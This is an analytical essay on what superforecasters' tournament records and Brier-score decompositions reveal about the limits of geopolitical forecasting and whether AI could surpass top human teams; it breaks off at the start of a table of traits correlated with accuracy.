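# What the skill of superforecasters shows about the limits of human forecasting

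## The dispute over a human limit, and how forecasts are scored

Geopolitical forecasting means putting probabilities on political and economic events before they happen, such as whether a certain president will still hold office at the end of January or whether a ratings agency will downgrade Greek debt by a set date. Since 2011, large tournaments have let researchers measure how well people do this, and some people do it much better than others. Psychologists called the best of them superforecasters, and they have become the usual benchmark for human skill at the task. It is disputed whether better minds, or machines, could forecast considerably more accurately than superforecasters, or whether superforecasters already extract nearly everything that anyone could know about such events in advance.

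In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the limit of forecasting is close to present human skill. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, is mainly about how fast AI will change society, and it uses forecasting as a test of whether machines can leave people far behind at mental work. Machines have done so in chess, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to speed, an advantage they think matters little in most real-world tasks. They write that many of those tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that nobody can avoid because chance plays a part in the events themselves, and that people already perform close to the limit this error sets. They predict that AI will never "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, least of all when the humans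 work in teams and have "simple automated tools" to help them.

Those qualifiers determine what would count against the prediction. A machine that beats the average member of the public, or a professor working alone, would not refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor mean opponents who are trained, have some software to help them, and preferably work in teams. They don't put a number on "meaningfully". They also admit that they do not know "how much slack to allow" for minor human weaknesses, and the one they name for forecasting is poor calibration, the habit of stating probabilities that don't match how often things happen. So if a machine won only by being better calibrated, they could fairly call the win small. This leaves plenty of room for dispute after the fact, but a large and lasting machine lead over the best human teams, on the same questions, would refute the prediction.

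The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, replied later that year in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accepts that some error is irreducible but sees "no reason to place this at the human level". It argues that people differ too much for there to be a single human level, and that forecasters once thought to be the best have repeatedly been surpassed. An observer looking for the upper limit would have picked professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and superforecasters in unassisted teams in 2020. The group thinks there is "probably some room to improve", but that "it may not be very much". It agrees that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, since forecasting is more plausibly near a theoretical maximum than, for instance, energy generation.

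Some of the disagreement is about what a limit is. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answered that they never meant a single, permanently fixed number. Better polling makes elections easier to forecast, and training helps people use the better polls. They deny that huge amounts of computation help in forecasting as they do in chess. On their account, trained teams with fairly simple tools can already forecast almost as accurately as possible.

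That makes the claim easier to defend but harder to test. The ceiling is the best accuracy attainable on a given set of questions, with given information, at a given time before the questions resolve, so forecasters in 1980 and 2020 had different ceilings. Irreducible error is the error that remains at the ceiling, and headroom is the difference between a forecaster's expected score and the score at the ceiling.

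In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote the reply for the AI Futures Project, has since called the prediction a "great test case" and conceded that he has found no decisive refutation of it. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time in September 2026. By November, Alexander judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. Parity is only the start of the test and doesn't favour either side, because machines would reach it whether they were about to stall or to keep improving.

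### Superforecasters and the Good Judgment Project

The word superforecaster comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded between 2011 and 2015. Five university-based groups competed to get the most accurate probabilities from large crowds of volunteers, on questions that IARPA chose. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning group, the Good Judgment Project (GJP), from the University of Pennsylvania. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA stopped funding the other groups after the second year.

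*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project selected superforecasters. The first season began with 2,246 people. At its end, the project put the 60 top performers, roughly the best 2%, into five teams of 12 for the following season. These were the first superforecasters, and the project continued to select top performers each year.

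Two features of this procedure affect how to interpret any later gap between superforecasters and other participants. The people superforecasters beat were not typical members of the public, because entry required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of psychological and political tests, and almost two thirds of the volunteers had some postgraduate training. Superforecasters also had other superforecasters to argue with from the second season on, so their scores reflect their teammates' influence as well as their own ability. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit the project's win not only to its elite teams but also to training against common biases, incentives for rigorous thinking in teams and prediction markets, and better aggregation algorithms, which combine many people's forecasts into one.

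### Questions, scores and difficulty

A tournament question has to be precise enough that nobody can dispute the answer afterwards. One GJP question asked whether there would be a "significant outbreak" of H5N1 bird flu in China in 2012, and defined "significant" as at least 20 people infected and five casualties. It opened on February 21 and was due to close on December 30, or earlier if the outbreak occurred. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed 199 questions from the first two seasons. Of these, 150 had two possible answers, and the others offered three to five outcomes or asked what would happen if some condition held. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could revise their estimates at any time before a question closed. The project averaged each person's score over days and then over questions.

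The score was the Brier score. For each possible outcome, take the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't), square it, and add up the squares. For someone who put 75% on an event that then happened:

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125

On the GJP's scale, a perfect forecast scores 0 and complete certainty in the wrong answer scores 2. Most later work counts only one of the two squared errors on a yes-or-no question, so its scale runs from 0 to 1, and a forecast that gives the correct answer a 75% chance scores 0.0625. A forecaster who always says 50% on such questions scores 0.5 on the GJP's scale and 0.25 on the shorter one. A reader who confuses the two scales will therefore think the error is half or twice its actual size.

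Squaring makes confident mistakes expensive. On the 0 to 2 scale, a forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. It also makes honesty the best policy. A forecaster who privately believes in a 75% chance and says so expects an average score of 0.375. Rounding up to 100% for effect, or retreating to a safe 50%, raises the expected score to 0.5 either way. (Even the honest forecaster expects 0.375 and not zero, which is irreducible error in miniature, if 75% really is the best estimate anyone could make.)

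A Brier score measures two abilities together, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the events a forecaster calls 70% likely should happen. Resolution is the ability to give different probabilities to events that turn out differently. To illustrate the difference with a made-up example, 50 of 100 yes-or-no questions resolve "yes", and a knowledgeable person can sort the questions into a likely pile of 50, where 40 events happen, and an unlikely pile of 50, where 10 happen.

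| Forecaster | Forecast for the likely pile | Forecast for the unlikely pile | Average Brier score (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 0.32 |
| Cara | 95% | 5% | 0.365 |

Ann's calibration is perfect, since half of everything she calls 50% likely happens, but she has no resolution. Ben has both, and Cara sorts the questions exactly as well as he does but overstates her confidence. A simple formula that pulls extreme forecasts towards the middle would make her forecasts match Ben's, whereas Ann could match them only by learning something about the world. This is why the allowance Narayanan and Kapoor want to make for poor calibration matters. A machine that scored 0.32 against Cara's 0.365 would have beaten her without knowing anything about the future that she didn't.

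Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Alexander points out that someone who gets 85% of questions right might be brilliant or hopeless, depending on whether the questions resemble "will the sun rise tomorrow morning". In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), also on Astral Codex Ten, he contrasts sport with geopolitics. When the best team in a league plays the worst, the odds might still be only 90 to 10, while the odds against the United States bombing Canada in the next month could easily be 99 to 1 or more. On a scale of 0 to 2, a forecaster who knew those odds exactly would average 0.18 on questions like the first and 0.02 on questions like the second, with the same skill.

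Timing has a similar effect, because questions get easier as the closing date approaches. In the GJP's second season, untrained volunteers working alone averaged 0.46 in a question's first week and 0.26 in its last, according to the 2014 paper by Mellers and colleagues. Superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the first week. Comparing an ordinary person's late forecasts with a superforecaster's early ones would therefore hide almost all of the difference in skill.

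A Brier score means little on its own, because it depends on how hard the questions were. The 743 forecasters in the 2015 analysis averaged 0.30. Giving every possible answer the same probability would have scored a worse 0.53 on the same questions, so the forecasters clearly knew something. But 0.30 would be a very poor score on questions with obvious answers, such as whether Canada will be bombed.

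Volunteers in the tournament also picked their own questions, and could improve their averages by picking easy ones. Mellers and colleagues dealt with this by standardising scores within each question, expressing each person's score as a distance above or below that question's average, in units of the spread among forecasters. This makes the comparison between people much fairer. It also discards the information needed to settle a dispute about limits, because a standardised score measures a forecaster's position relative to the others rather than their distance from the ceiling.

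### Three readings of a skill gap

Suppose that on the same questions, over the same days, ordinary volunteers average 0.40 and superforecasters 0.25 on the 0 to 2 scale. (The numbers are invented, though not wildly unlike real ones.) If the gap persists over enough questions to rule out luck, it could mean any of the following:

- There is room above typical people. The gap establishes this much by itself, at least for people like the volunteers. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept it at no cost, since their prediction concerns trained humans and, above all, teams.
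- There is room above the best people too. The ceiling might be at 0.10, in which case superforecasters are one more stage in a series that better methods or machines will continue. The AI Futures Project expects at least some room of this kind.
- The best people are already at the limit, or so close that the remainder hardly matters. The ceiling might be at 0.24, and the gap would then measure how much available information ordinary volunteers fail to use.

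Scores of 0.40 and 0.25 are as compatible with a ceiling at 0.10 as with one at 0.24, so choosing between the last two readings takes other evidence. The people who hold those readings also disagree less than the pure forms of the readings suggest. Alexander thinks it should be uncontroversial that some room exists above current levels, if only a fraction of a percent, because even the best human forecaster sometimes has a bad day. Narayanan and Kapoor say "near" the limit and "almost" all there is to get. The two sides still disagree about how much room there is. If the ceiling is at 0.24, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would hold, but if it is at 0.10, a machine good enough to reach it would prove them wrong.

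## What a gap between forecasters can and cannot prove

A superforecaster's score combines mistakes with the effects of chance, and a results table shows only the total. Separating the two would show how far the best forecasters are from the highest possible accuracy. This is easy in theory, but for real questions it requires the true probability of each event, which nobody observes.

### Chance and error in a Brier score

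The algebra is simplest on the 0 to 1 scale, where a forecast f scores (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't. Let q be the best probability that anyone could give the event from the information available that day. The event then happens with probability q, so the expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q − 2qf + f²

Adding and subtracting q² turns this into

q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The forecast f doesn't appear in q(1 − q), so the forecaster can't change that part. This irreducible error is 0.25 for a true coin toss and about 0.01 for an event with a 99% chance. The rest, (f − q)², is the headroom. It is zero when f equals q and grows with the square of the miss, so being ten percentage points off adds 0.01 to the error and being twenty points off adds 0.04.

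When two people forecast the same questions, their expected scores include the same irreducible error, so the gap between those scores is the worse forecaster's headroom minus the better one's. Because headroom can't be negative, the worse forecaster's must be at least as large as the gap. The better forecaster's could be anything from zero to their entire expected score.

### Two worlds with the same record

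Suppose a superforecaster gives each of many events an 80% chance, and 80% of them happen. An ordinary forecaster gives each of the same events a 65% chance. The superforecaster scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and the ordinary forecaster scores 0.8 × 0.35² + 0.2 × 0.65² = 0.1825.

In world A, each of these events had a true chance of 80%. In world B, a random half of them had a true chance of 99% and the other half had 61%, which averages 80%.

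| Brier scores, 0 to 1 scale | World A | World B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irreducible error | 0.160 | 0.124 |
| Superforecaster's headroom | 0 | 0.036 |
| Ordinary forecaster's headroom | 0.0225 | 0.059 |
| Superforecaster's score | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary forecaster's score | 0.1825 | 0.1825 |

The forecasts, the share of events that happen and the gap are the same in both worlds. In world A the superforecaster is at the ceiling, but in world B the superforecaster is further from the ceiling than the ordinary forecaster is from the superforecaster. In another possible world, the best available information settles every event in advance, so the ceiling is 0 and the superforecaster could still improve by the full 0.16. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) make the same point about computer programs that assign probabilities. A program with a Brier score of 0.15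 might be giving the best possible probabilities or poor ones.

The superforecaster's perfect calibration doesn't help tell the worlds apart. Perez-Lebel and colleagues write that people commonly mistake well-calibrated probabilities for the true ones. In their example, a program gives everyone in a group a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of the group do have cancer. But it could be that everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do, and a doctor would want to know which half a patient is in.

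Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, divide the expected score into three parts, which separates what a record can reveal from what it can't. If c is how often events happen when the forecaster says f, the score is the average of

(f − c)² + (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

Here (f − c)² is miscalibration and (c − q)² is information loss, the error from giving the same probability to events that should have received different ones. The headroom is their sum. For the ordinary forecaster, miscalibration is (0.65 − 0.8)² = 0.0225, which is the whole gap, so adding 15 percentage points to every forecast would close it.

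Anyone with enough past forecasts can estimate c and therefore measure miscalibration, but information loss depends on q. The older and more common breakdown doesn't separate out information loss. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), DeGroot and Fienberg showed in 1983 that scores of this kind consist of calibration loss and "refinement loss". In the example, refinement loss is c(1 − c), or 0.16 in both worlds. It combines the superforecaster's hidden room for improvement with pure chance.

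Only someone who could tell the two kinds of event apart beforehand could reveal world B. A rival who said 99% about one kind and 61% about the other would score 0.124, and across about a hundred independent questions that lead would usually be too big to attribute to luck. An analyst can sometimes separate the two kinds without being a better forecaster overall. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take cases that received the same probability, split them by some other characteristic, and compare how often the event occurs in each part. If half the events forecast at 70% happen 60% of the time and the other half 80% of the time, the forecaster's score could improve by at least 0.01. Using this method, they found that modern image and language classifiers left information unused, notably on data unlike their training data.

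The method gives only a minimum for the headroom, because a better split might reveal more. Failing to find a split doesn't establish that we are in world A, since the same thing would happen in a world B where nobody has thought of the right distinction. The analyst must also split the events by something known in advance. Sorting old questions by whether they came true would appear to show 0.16 of headroom even in world A.

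### How the ceiling moves with information, effort and time

World A and world B could be the same world. Suppose newspaper readers can do no better than give every event in a set an 80% chance, but a diplomat who has read the private cables can tell which events have a 99% chance and which have a 61% chance. The irreducible error is then 0.16 for the newspaper readers and 0.124 for the diplomat. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, write that claims about irreducibility are "entirely conditional on information sets". They think nobody can know whether researchers have removed all the reducible error, or even how close they are to doing so.

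Narayanan and Kapoor attribute irreducible error to chance in the events themselves. Read strictly, this is the error that would remain even for someone who knew everything relevant about the present, including secrets. If people were near that limit, learning those secrets would hardly improve their forecasts, which is hard to believe for coups or cabinet reshuffles. Their later remark that better polls make elections easier to forecast fits a milder reading, in which the limit depends on the available information as well as on the event. The milder claim is more plausible, but a fair test of it has to give humans and machines the same information. If a machine won because it had data the human team lacked, greater accuracy would have been possible for it, and its win wouldn't prove that the humans had failed to make full use of the information they had.

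"Available" information is hard to define because how much a forecaster can read depends on effort. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It answered in five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost him $8, whereas human superforecasters might spend weeks on a question. If available information means everything published, a machine that wins by reading more shows that human forecasters had room to improve. If it means what a team can read before the deadline, the machine and the team had different limits on their accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor think speed is irrelevant to most tasks, so they would presumably have to accept the broader meaning.

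The ceiling on accuracy also rises as the event gets closer. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, warn against comparing forecasts made before a process starts with forecasts made after "peeking" at its early stages. For example, a film's total takings are much easier to predict after the opening weekend.

Martin and colleagues faced the two-worlds problem when they tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter. An earlier model was very well calibrated on average but explained only about a third of the variation between individual posts. With more information, including how identical content had done before, they explained more, so some of the variation that could easily have passed for chance was predictable. They still explained less than half of the total variation, and they suspect that most of the rest cannot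 be predicted. In their simulations, perfect knowledge allowed much higher accuracy, but even small errors in judging a post's quality considerably lowered the accuracy they could reach.

### Arguments from human variety and past records

The AI Futures Project hasn't measured q either. It uses general facts about people to argue that a limit at the human level would be a strange coincidence.

Superforecasters' lead over ordinary people shows that forecasting has no single human level, and it would refute a claim that people in general are near the limit. It doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which concerns trained teams with simple tools. The AI Futures Project itself accepts such teams as the state of the art.

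Superforecasters' lead over other forecasters shows that forecasting isn't purely a matter of luck. But even when a game rewards skill, people may already play it as well as it can be played. In noughts and crosses, practised players beat beginners, but no machine can beat a practised player who pays attention.

The group's next argument is that talent has a long tail. The most skilled person in a city of a million will surpass the most skilled person in a village of 100, and the best in the world will surpass both. This seems right about talent, but a long tail of talent needn't produce a long tail of scores. Suppose that in world A the village's best forecaster typically misses q by 16 percentage points, and that each larger population produces a champion who misses by half as much. (These numbers are invented.)

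| Best forecaster in | Typical miss | Headroom | Expected Brier score (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the village | 16 points | 0.0256 | 0.1856 |
| the city | 8 points | 0.0064 | 0.1664 |
| the country | 4 points | 0.0016 | 0.1616 |
| the world | 2 points | 0.0004 | 0.1604 |

Each champion loses the title to someone twice as precise. But headroom, the room left for improvement, is the square of a forecaster's miss, so the gains shrink fourfold at every step. Distinguishing the country's champion from a perfect forecaster would take well over a thousand independent questions. Larger populations also contain more lucky people, so the top score in a big tournament overstates the winner's skill unless the winner can repeat it.

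Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post debated what the evidence for a real limit on ability would look like. One argued that if people were near a limit, the best of them would be clumped just below it. In this commenter's view, the best mathematician in a group instead gets steadily better as the group grows, all the way up to Einstein, which looks like ordinary human variation. Another replied that the best people are clumped, since Aristotle, Euler and Einstein seem to be in roughly the same league even though the world's population grew enormously between them. A third pointed out that the human pelvis restricts brain size, so geniuses might be clumped because of a limit on humans rather than on what is possible.

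If the top superforecasters had nearly equal scores, they might all be near the ceiling on accuracy. They might also read the same news, use the same methods and copy one another's estimates, and so all miss the same distinction between events that are 99% likely and events that are 61% likely. A clear spread in their scores, after researchers allowed for luck, would show that the forecasters below the leader had room to improve, but not whether the leader did.

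The argument from successive record-holders goes further because it is about the leaders themselves. Pundits, single superforecasters and unassisted teams would each have looked like the limit in their day, and something better overtook each of them. The AI Futures Project compares thinking that the current leader has reached the limit to learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles per hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

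A run of broken records is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure the latest one will stand. It is weaker evidence of how much improvement is still possible, because records can keep falling while they approach a limit. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post gave the example of runners who improve on the mile record by four seconds in one generation and by two in the next. If the gains kept halving, the record would fall forever, but by less than two more seconds in total. To tell whether forecasting is approaching a limit like this or can still improve a lot, we would need the size of each improvement, measured on the same questions. The argument as the AI Futures Project gives it includes only the order of the winners.

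The three steps may also not belong in one series. The group says that Tetlock was the first to really investigate the subject, around 1985, so an observer in 1980 would have been naming famous people without any scores to go on. The move from pundits to superforecasters was therefore partly a change from not measuring to measuring. The ceiling may also have risen in the meantime, so better forecasts don't necessarily mean that forecasters used up headroom. Comparing single superforecasters with their teams avoids both problems, because they can answer the same questions in the same year. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander adds a later step, the Samotsvety team, which he says consistently beats ordinary superforecasters. If so, ordinary superforecasters have headroom, though Samotsvety may or may not have any.

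The comparison with the speed of light is a little unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who put the limit near human skill because they think events are noisy. *Limits to prediction* (Salganik and Narayanan, 2024) starts from the observation that predictive accuracy falls well short of what researchers and companies have led people to expect. But that shortfall alone cannot show whether events are inherently unpredictable, because, as Martin and colleagues point out, inadequate methods may produce the same result.

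The last argument is that human abilities developed on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible Brier score, so it would be odd if people had reached it. That is a fair objection to anyone who thinks evolution tuned the brain for forecasting. But people can perform perfectly at a task evolution didn't select for, as they do at noughts and crosses, where perfect play is easy to find. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that biology sets the level of human ability, noting in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that modern people differ little from their distant ancestors in biology but enormously in knowledge and tools.

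So the evolutionary argument depends on whether good forecasting is hard to find. Daniel Reeves, who has studied prediction markets, thinks it mostly isn't. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he argues that most of the things people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather. A simple rule might give the stronger of two good sports teams a 60% chance, and in his view even a superintelligence could hardly improve on it. If cheap methods capture most of what anyone can know, careful people will end up near the ceiling whatever evolution selected for. (Reeves adds that this would reveal little about other fields, where he expects AI to leave people far behind.)

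Alexander also uses the weather to answer a similar objection in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. Nobody can forecast it six months ahead, but forecasts six days ahead are much better than they were in 1990. Chaos guarantees a barrier somewhere, but he thinks it is unclear whether that barrier is close to the current best or "light-years beyond it".

The AI Futures Project's argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its rhetoric suggests, and the group more or less accepts this in a footnote. It writes that nobody understands the limits to forecasting well enough to say where they are, and that present performance could turn out to be the limit. It complains that Narayanan and Kapoor haven't provided much evidence either way, which seems justified, but the same complaint applies to the AI Futures Project.

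### Whether the claim could turn out to be wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor described in advance the human forecasters that AI would have to beat. Had they instead named whoever held the current record as the limit, they could never have been proved wrong, because each new record would move the limit. If AI won, a defender could still dispute whether its lead was meaningful, and might also say that the machine had better information or that the humans should have had the machine's help. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay supports this last reply, since it denies that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people using AI. But the prediction itself allows the humans only "simple automated tools", which ought to exclude a first-rate AI forecaster.

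In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the charge that their worldview is "almost tautological" by saying that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. They were writing about their whole outlook on AI. Their prediction about forecasting is one of the easier parts to prove wrong, because it rules out something that people could observe.

The claim that it is possible to forecast better than the best humans is much harder to refute. Even if every attempt to beat them failed, there might still be an undiscovered distinction that separates the 99% events from the 61% events. The claim can be refuted only if someone says how much better forecasts could get, or by when. Alexander came close to doing so on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, when he wrote that two years should be enough to see whether AI forecasters plateau at the level of the best humans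 or keep improving.

Machines merely matching superforecasters won't settle the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a report on its own test of AI forecasters, treats the superforecasters' median as a "human reference point" that machines may exceed. A long plateau at that level would make world A more likely, especially if the machines had reached it by methods unlike the human ones. The plateau would be weaker evidence if the machines had all learned from human writing and read the same news as the superforecasters, because they might then be overlooking the same things.

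## Tournament records: how large the gap is and whether it lasts

Someone finishes first in every forecasting season, even if no one has skill. The superforecasters' lead is therefore evidence of ability only if it also appears on questions that weren't used to select them and lasts into later seasons. It does both, but the GJP changed the superforecasters' circumstances as soon as it had selected them, which makes their lead in later seasons harder to interpret.

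### The size of the lead

More than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions in the IARPA tournament, according to Schoemaker and Tetlock's *Superforecasting* (2016). The university teams had to beat the average forecast of a control group by 20% in the first year, rising to 50% by the fourth. Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) cites these targets from the 2015 book *Superforecasting* by Tetlock and Dan Gardner. Tetlock and colleagues report that the GJP's best algorithm beat the control group by 60%. In the second season, an average of the superforecasters' forecasts already beat IARPA's target for the fourth.

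Those percentages describe combined forecasts, which can be excellent even if no single contributor is. The scores of individuals are more useful here. The first 60 superforecasters were not quite the 60 best scorers of the first season, because the project had spread its volunteers over twelve experimental conditions, with different training and different amounts of contact between forecasters, and it took the top five from each. In the second season they faced new questions. The 2014 paper by Mellers and colleagues gives these average Brier scores, on the 0 to 2 scale, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

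| Second-season group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

The superforecasters led untrained people working alone by about 0.20 at every stage. Trained members of ordinary teams are a fairer comparison, since they also had teammates to argue with. The superforecasters led them by 0.15 in the first week and 0.09 after that.

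Some of the gap could come from the choice of questions, because these are raw scores and volunteers chose which questions to answer. Superforecasters answered 95 on average, and members of ordinary teams answered 61. But superforecasters were still well ahead after Mellers and colleagues standardised the scores within each question. Superforecasters also revised far more often, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. Old forecasts left standing don't explain the gap, though, because the scores in the table cover only forecasts that people made during the period being scored.

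In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to make some allowance for poor calibration, so it matters whether the superforecasters' lead came from calibration or from resolution. Superforecasters were better at both, but Mellers and colleagues attribute their accuracy in large part to resolution. The project's forecasters had little room to improve their calibration. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift, Minster and colleagues, 2017) found that over three years they were overconfident by only about 3%, and by 1% if they had both training and teammates. Reducing everyone's confidence by formula would therefore not have turned ordinary volunteers into superforecasters.

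The GJP's commercial successor, Good Judgment Inc, still sells superforecasters' predictions. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a study done for the company, compares superforecasters with users of Good Judgment Open, a public site that anyone can join. It covers 108 questions that ran on both platforms over six years, and matches forecasts by question and day so that neither group had later news. On the 0 to 2 scale, superforecasters averaged 0.166 and the public 0.259.

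The company has an obvious interest in that result, and the public users were not very committed. On average, they answered fewer than three of the 108 questions, while superforecasters answered 25. Combining each group's forecasts lowered the public's score to 0.195 and the superforecasters' to 0.146, which removed nearly half the gap. So a good part of the public's disadvantage came from individual errors that cancel out when forecasts are combined. Miscalibration explains little of the disadvantage here too. The public's probabilities were off by about seven percentage points on average, which adds only about 0.01 to their score.

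Superforecasters are also more accurate even when they forecast much earlier than other people. Karvetski found that the public's average error 30 days before a question resolved was larger than the superforecasters' at any point up to 300 days before. Kokotajlo quotes a similar claim from Tetlock and Gardner's book, that superforecasters in the original tournament were more accurate looking 300 days ahead than regular forecasters were looking 100 days ahead. If this is right, ordinary forecasters were failing to use information that had been available for months. I would not take the number of days literally, though, because the comparison is between different sets of questions. The 300-day forecasts come only from long questions, while the 30-day forecasts also include short ones. If the long questions were easier, the comparison would overstate the lead.

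Another of Karvetski's comparisons overstates the superforecasters' advantage. On days when the public scored 0.5, no better than a coin toss, superforecasters averaged 0.28. When the public scored 2.0, the worst possible, they averaged 1.22. Selecting the days on which one group did worst makes almost any other group look good, because some of the first group's errors on those days were due to chance, and the second group had no reason to share them. A similar problem arises when a project picks people for their good scores.

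### Whether the lead lasts

A forecaster's score for a season depends partly on skill and partly on luck. The top scorers have usually had more of both than other forecasters, but only the skill carries over, so their average score should move back towards everyone else's the next season. This effect, called regression to the mean, is stronger when the correlation between the two seasons' scores is lower. If the correlation is zero, last year's top scorers should on average do no better than anyone else this year. If it is 0.65, a group that finished two standard deviations above the mean should finish about 1.3 above it the next time.

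Tetlock and colleagues report that the project informally asked experts how its elite teams would perform, and that the answers contradicted one another. Some experts expected the "supers" to regress because they had been lucky, or the title to make them overconfident. Others pointed out that past performance and IQ are the best predictors of future performance, and expected the title and clever teammates to help.

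As the optimists expected, the superforecasters as a group did not fall back at all in the second season. Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that the group did not regress toward the mean for two years in a row, staying accurate across hundreds of questions on many topics.

People discussing this record often cite two other figures: about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between forecasters' results in successive years was 0.65. Kokotajlo traces both to page 104 of Tetlock and Gardner's book. He takes the first to mean that seven in ten were again in the top 2%, and calls this "some regression to the mean". That needn't contradict the papers, since a group's average can hold steady while some members drop out of the top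 and others improve.

The two figures are hard to reconcile. If scores follow a bell curve in both years and the correlation is 0.65, only about 27% of one year's top 2% should make the top 2% again, compared with 2% if skill played no part. For 70% to do so, the correlation would have to be about 0.95. The project may have used a looser definition of keeping one's status than Kokotajlo assumes, or superforecasters' scores may have been much steadier than other people's. But we also know that something happened between the seasons to keep them at the top.

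### Talent and treatment

The project gave each of its top scorers an exalted title and eleven very able teammates. Mellers and colleagues compare the effect to a "steroid injection" and say that effort and communication far exceeded their expectations. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that members of the elite teams were also more likely than others to share relevant news and question their teammates. So the forecasters whose scores would be expected to regress toward the mean also got the best working conditions.

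The two effects may have cancelled out. In the example above, a group two standard deviations ahead should have fallen to 1.3. If the new teams and the new title added 0.7, the group would have finished two standard deviations ahead again, and luck would have seemed to play no part in the first season. Nobody has measured how much the teams and title actually added. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They would like to tell some regular forecasters that they are promising late bloomers, and to see how superforecasters do if nobody calls them super. A direct test of the teams would randomly assign half of a season's top scorers to elite teams and half to ordinary ones.

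The 2015 paper on identifying and cultivating superforecasters concludes that they are "partly discovered and partly created". It offers four explanations for their performance, which it calls mutually reinforcing: cognitive abilities and styles, task-specific skills, motivation and commitment, and enriched environments. Being selected as superforecasters gave them at least the enriched environments, and probably some of the motivation.

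Cleaner evidence that skill persists, and that results are not mostly luck, comes from forecasters who were not selected for the elite teams. Mellers and colleagues analyzed 743 of them and identified the 100 best and 100 worst after the first 25 questions had closed, when these people had attempted only about 15 questions each. Over the remaining 174 questions, the early leaders stayed ahead by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. People who did well on one kind of question, or on one region of the world, also tended to do well on the others.

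Even this persistence is partly due to the forecasters' environment. The project had presumably assigned many of the early leaders at random to a team or to training, and most of them kept those advantages for the second season. Team membership correlated with accuracy at 0.30, more strongly than any of the intelligence tests did.

Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020), in *Superforecasting reality check*, ran a tournament without elite teams. They recruited 314 people from one EU country, mostly from academia and the public sector, of whom 195 answered nearly all of the 14 questions over nine months. Participants were anonymous, and the organisers told them not to contact one another. To become a candidate, a forecaster had to rank in the top 2% on at least five of the first six questions, and to be confirmed they had to do so again on six of the last eight. Two of the three candidates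 were confirmed. By the same kind of rule, 38 of a possible 49 people stayed in the top quarter.

Katsagounos and colleagues put the odds of passing even the first stage by luck at about two in a hundred million. That estimate assumes the questions were independent, which I doubt. On any one question, the forecaster who was most certain of the right answer scores best. If most of the events in the questions never happened, someone who habitually says 1% where others say 15% will repeatedly score near the top without special knowledge. That boldness may well be justified, but 14 questions are too few to tell. The very high consistency in the top quarter also looks more like the result of a stable habit than like the persistence the GJP found, a correlation of 0.65. The study is only mild evidence that high performance persists without elite teams.

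### What accurate forecasters have in common

The traits that predict accuracy give some idea of how much of the gap comes from rare talent. Mellers and colleagues gave their forecasters a set of tests beforehand and tracked their behaviour during the tournament. The correlations with accuracy were as follows (the paper reports them as negative, because a low Brier score is good):

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
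| --- | --- |
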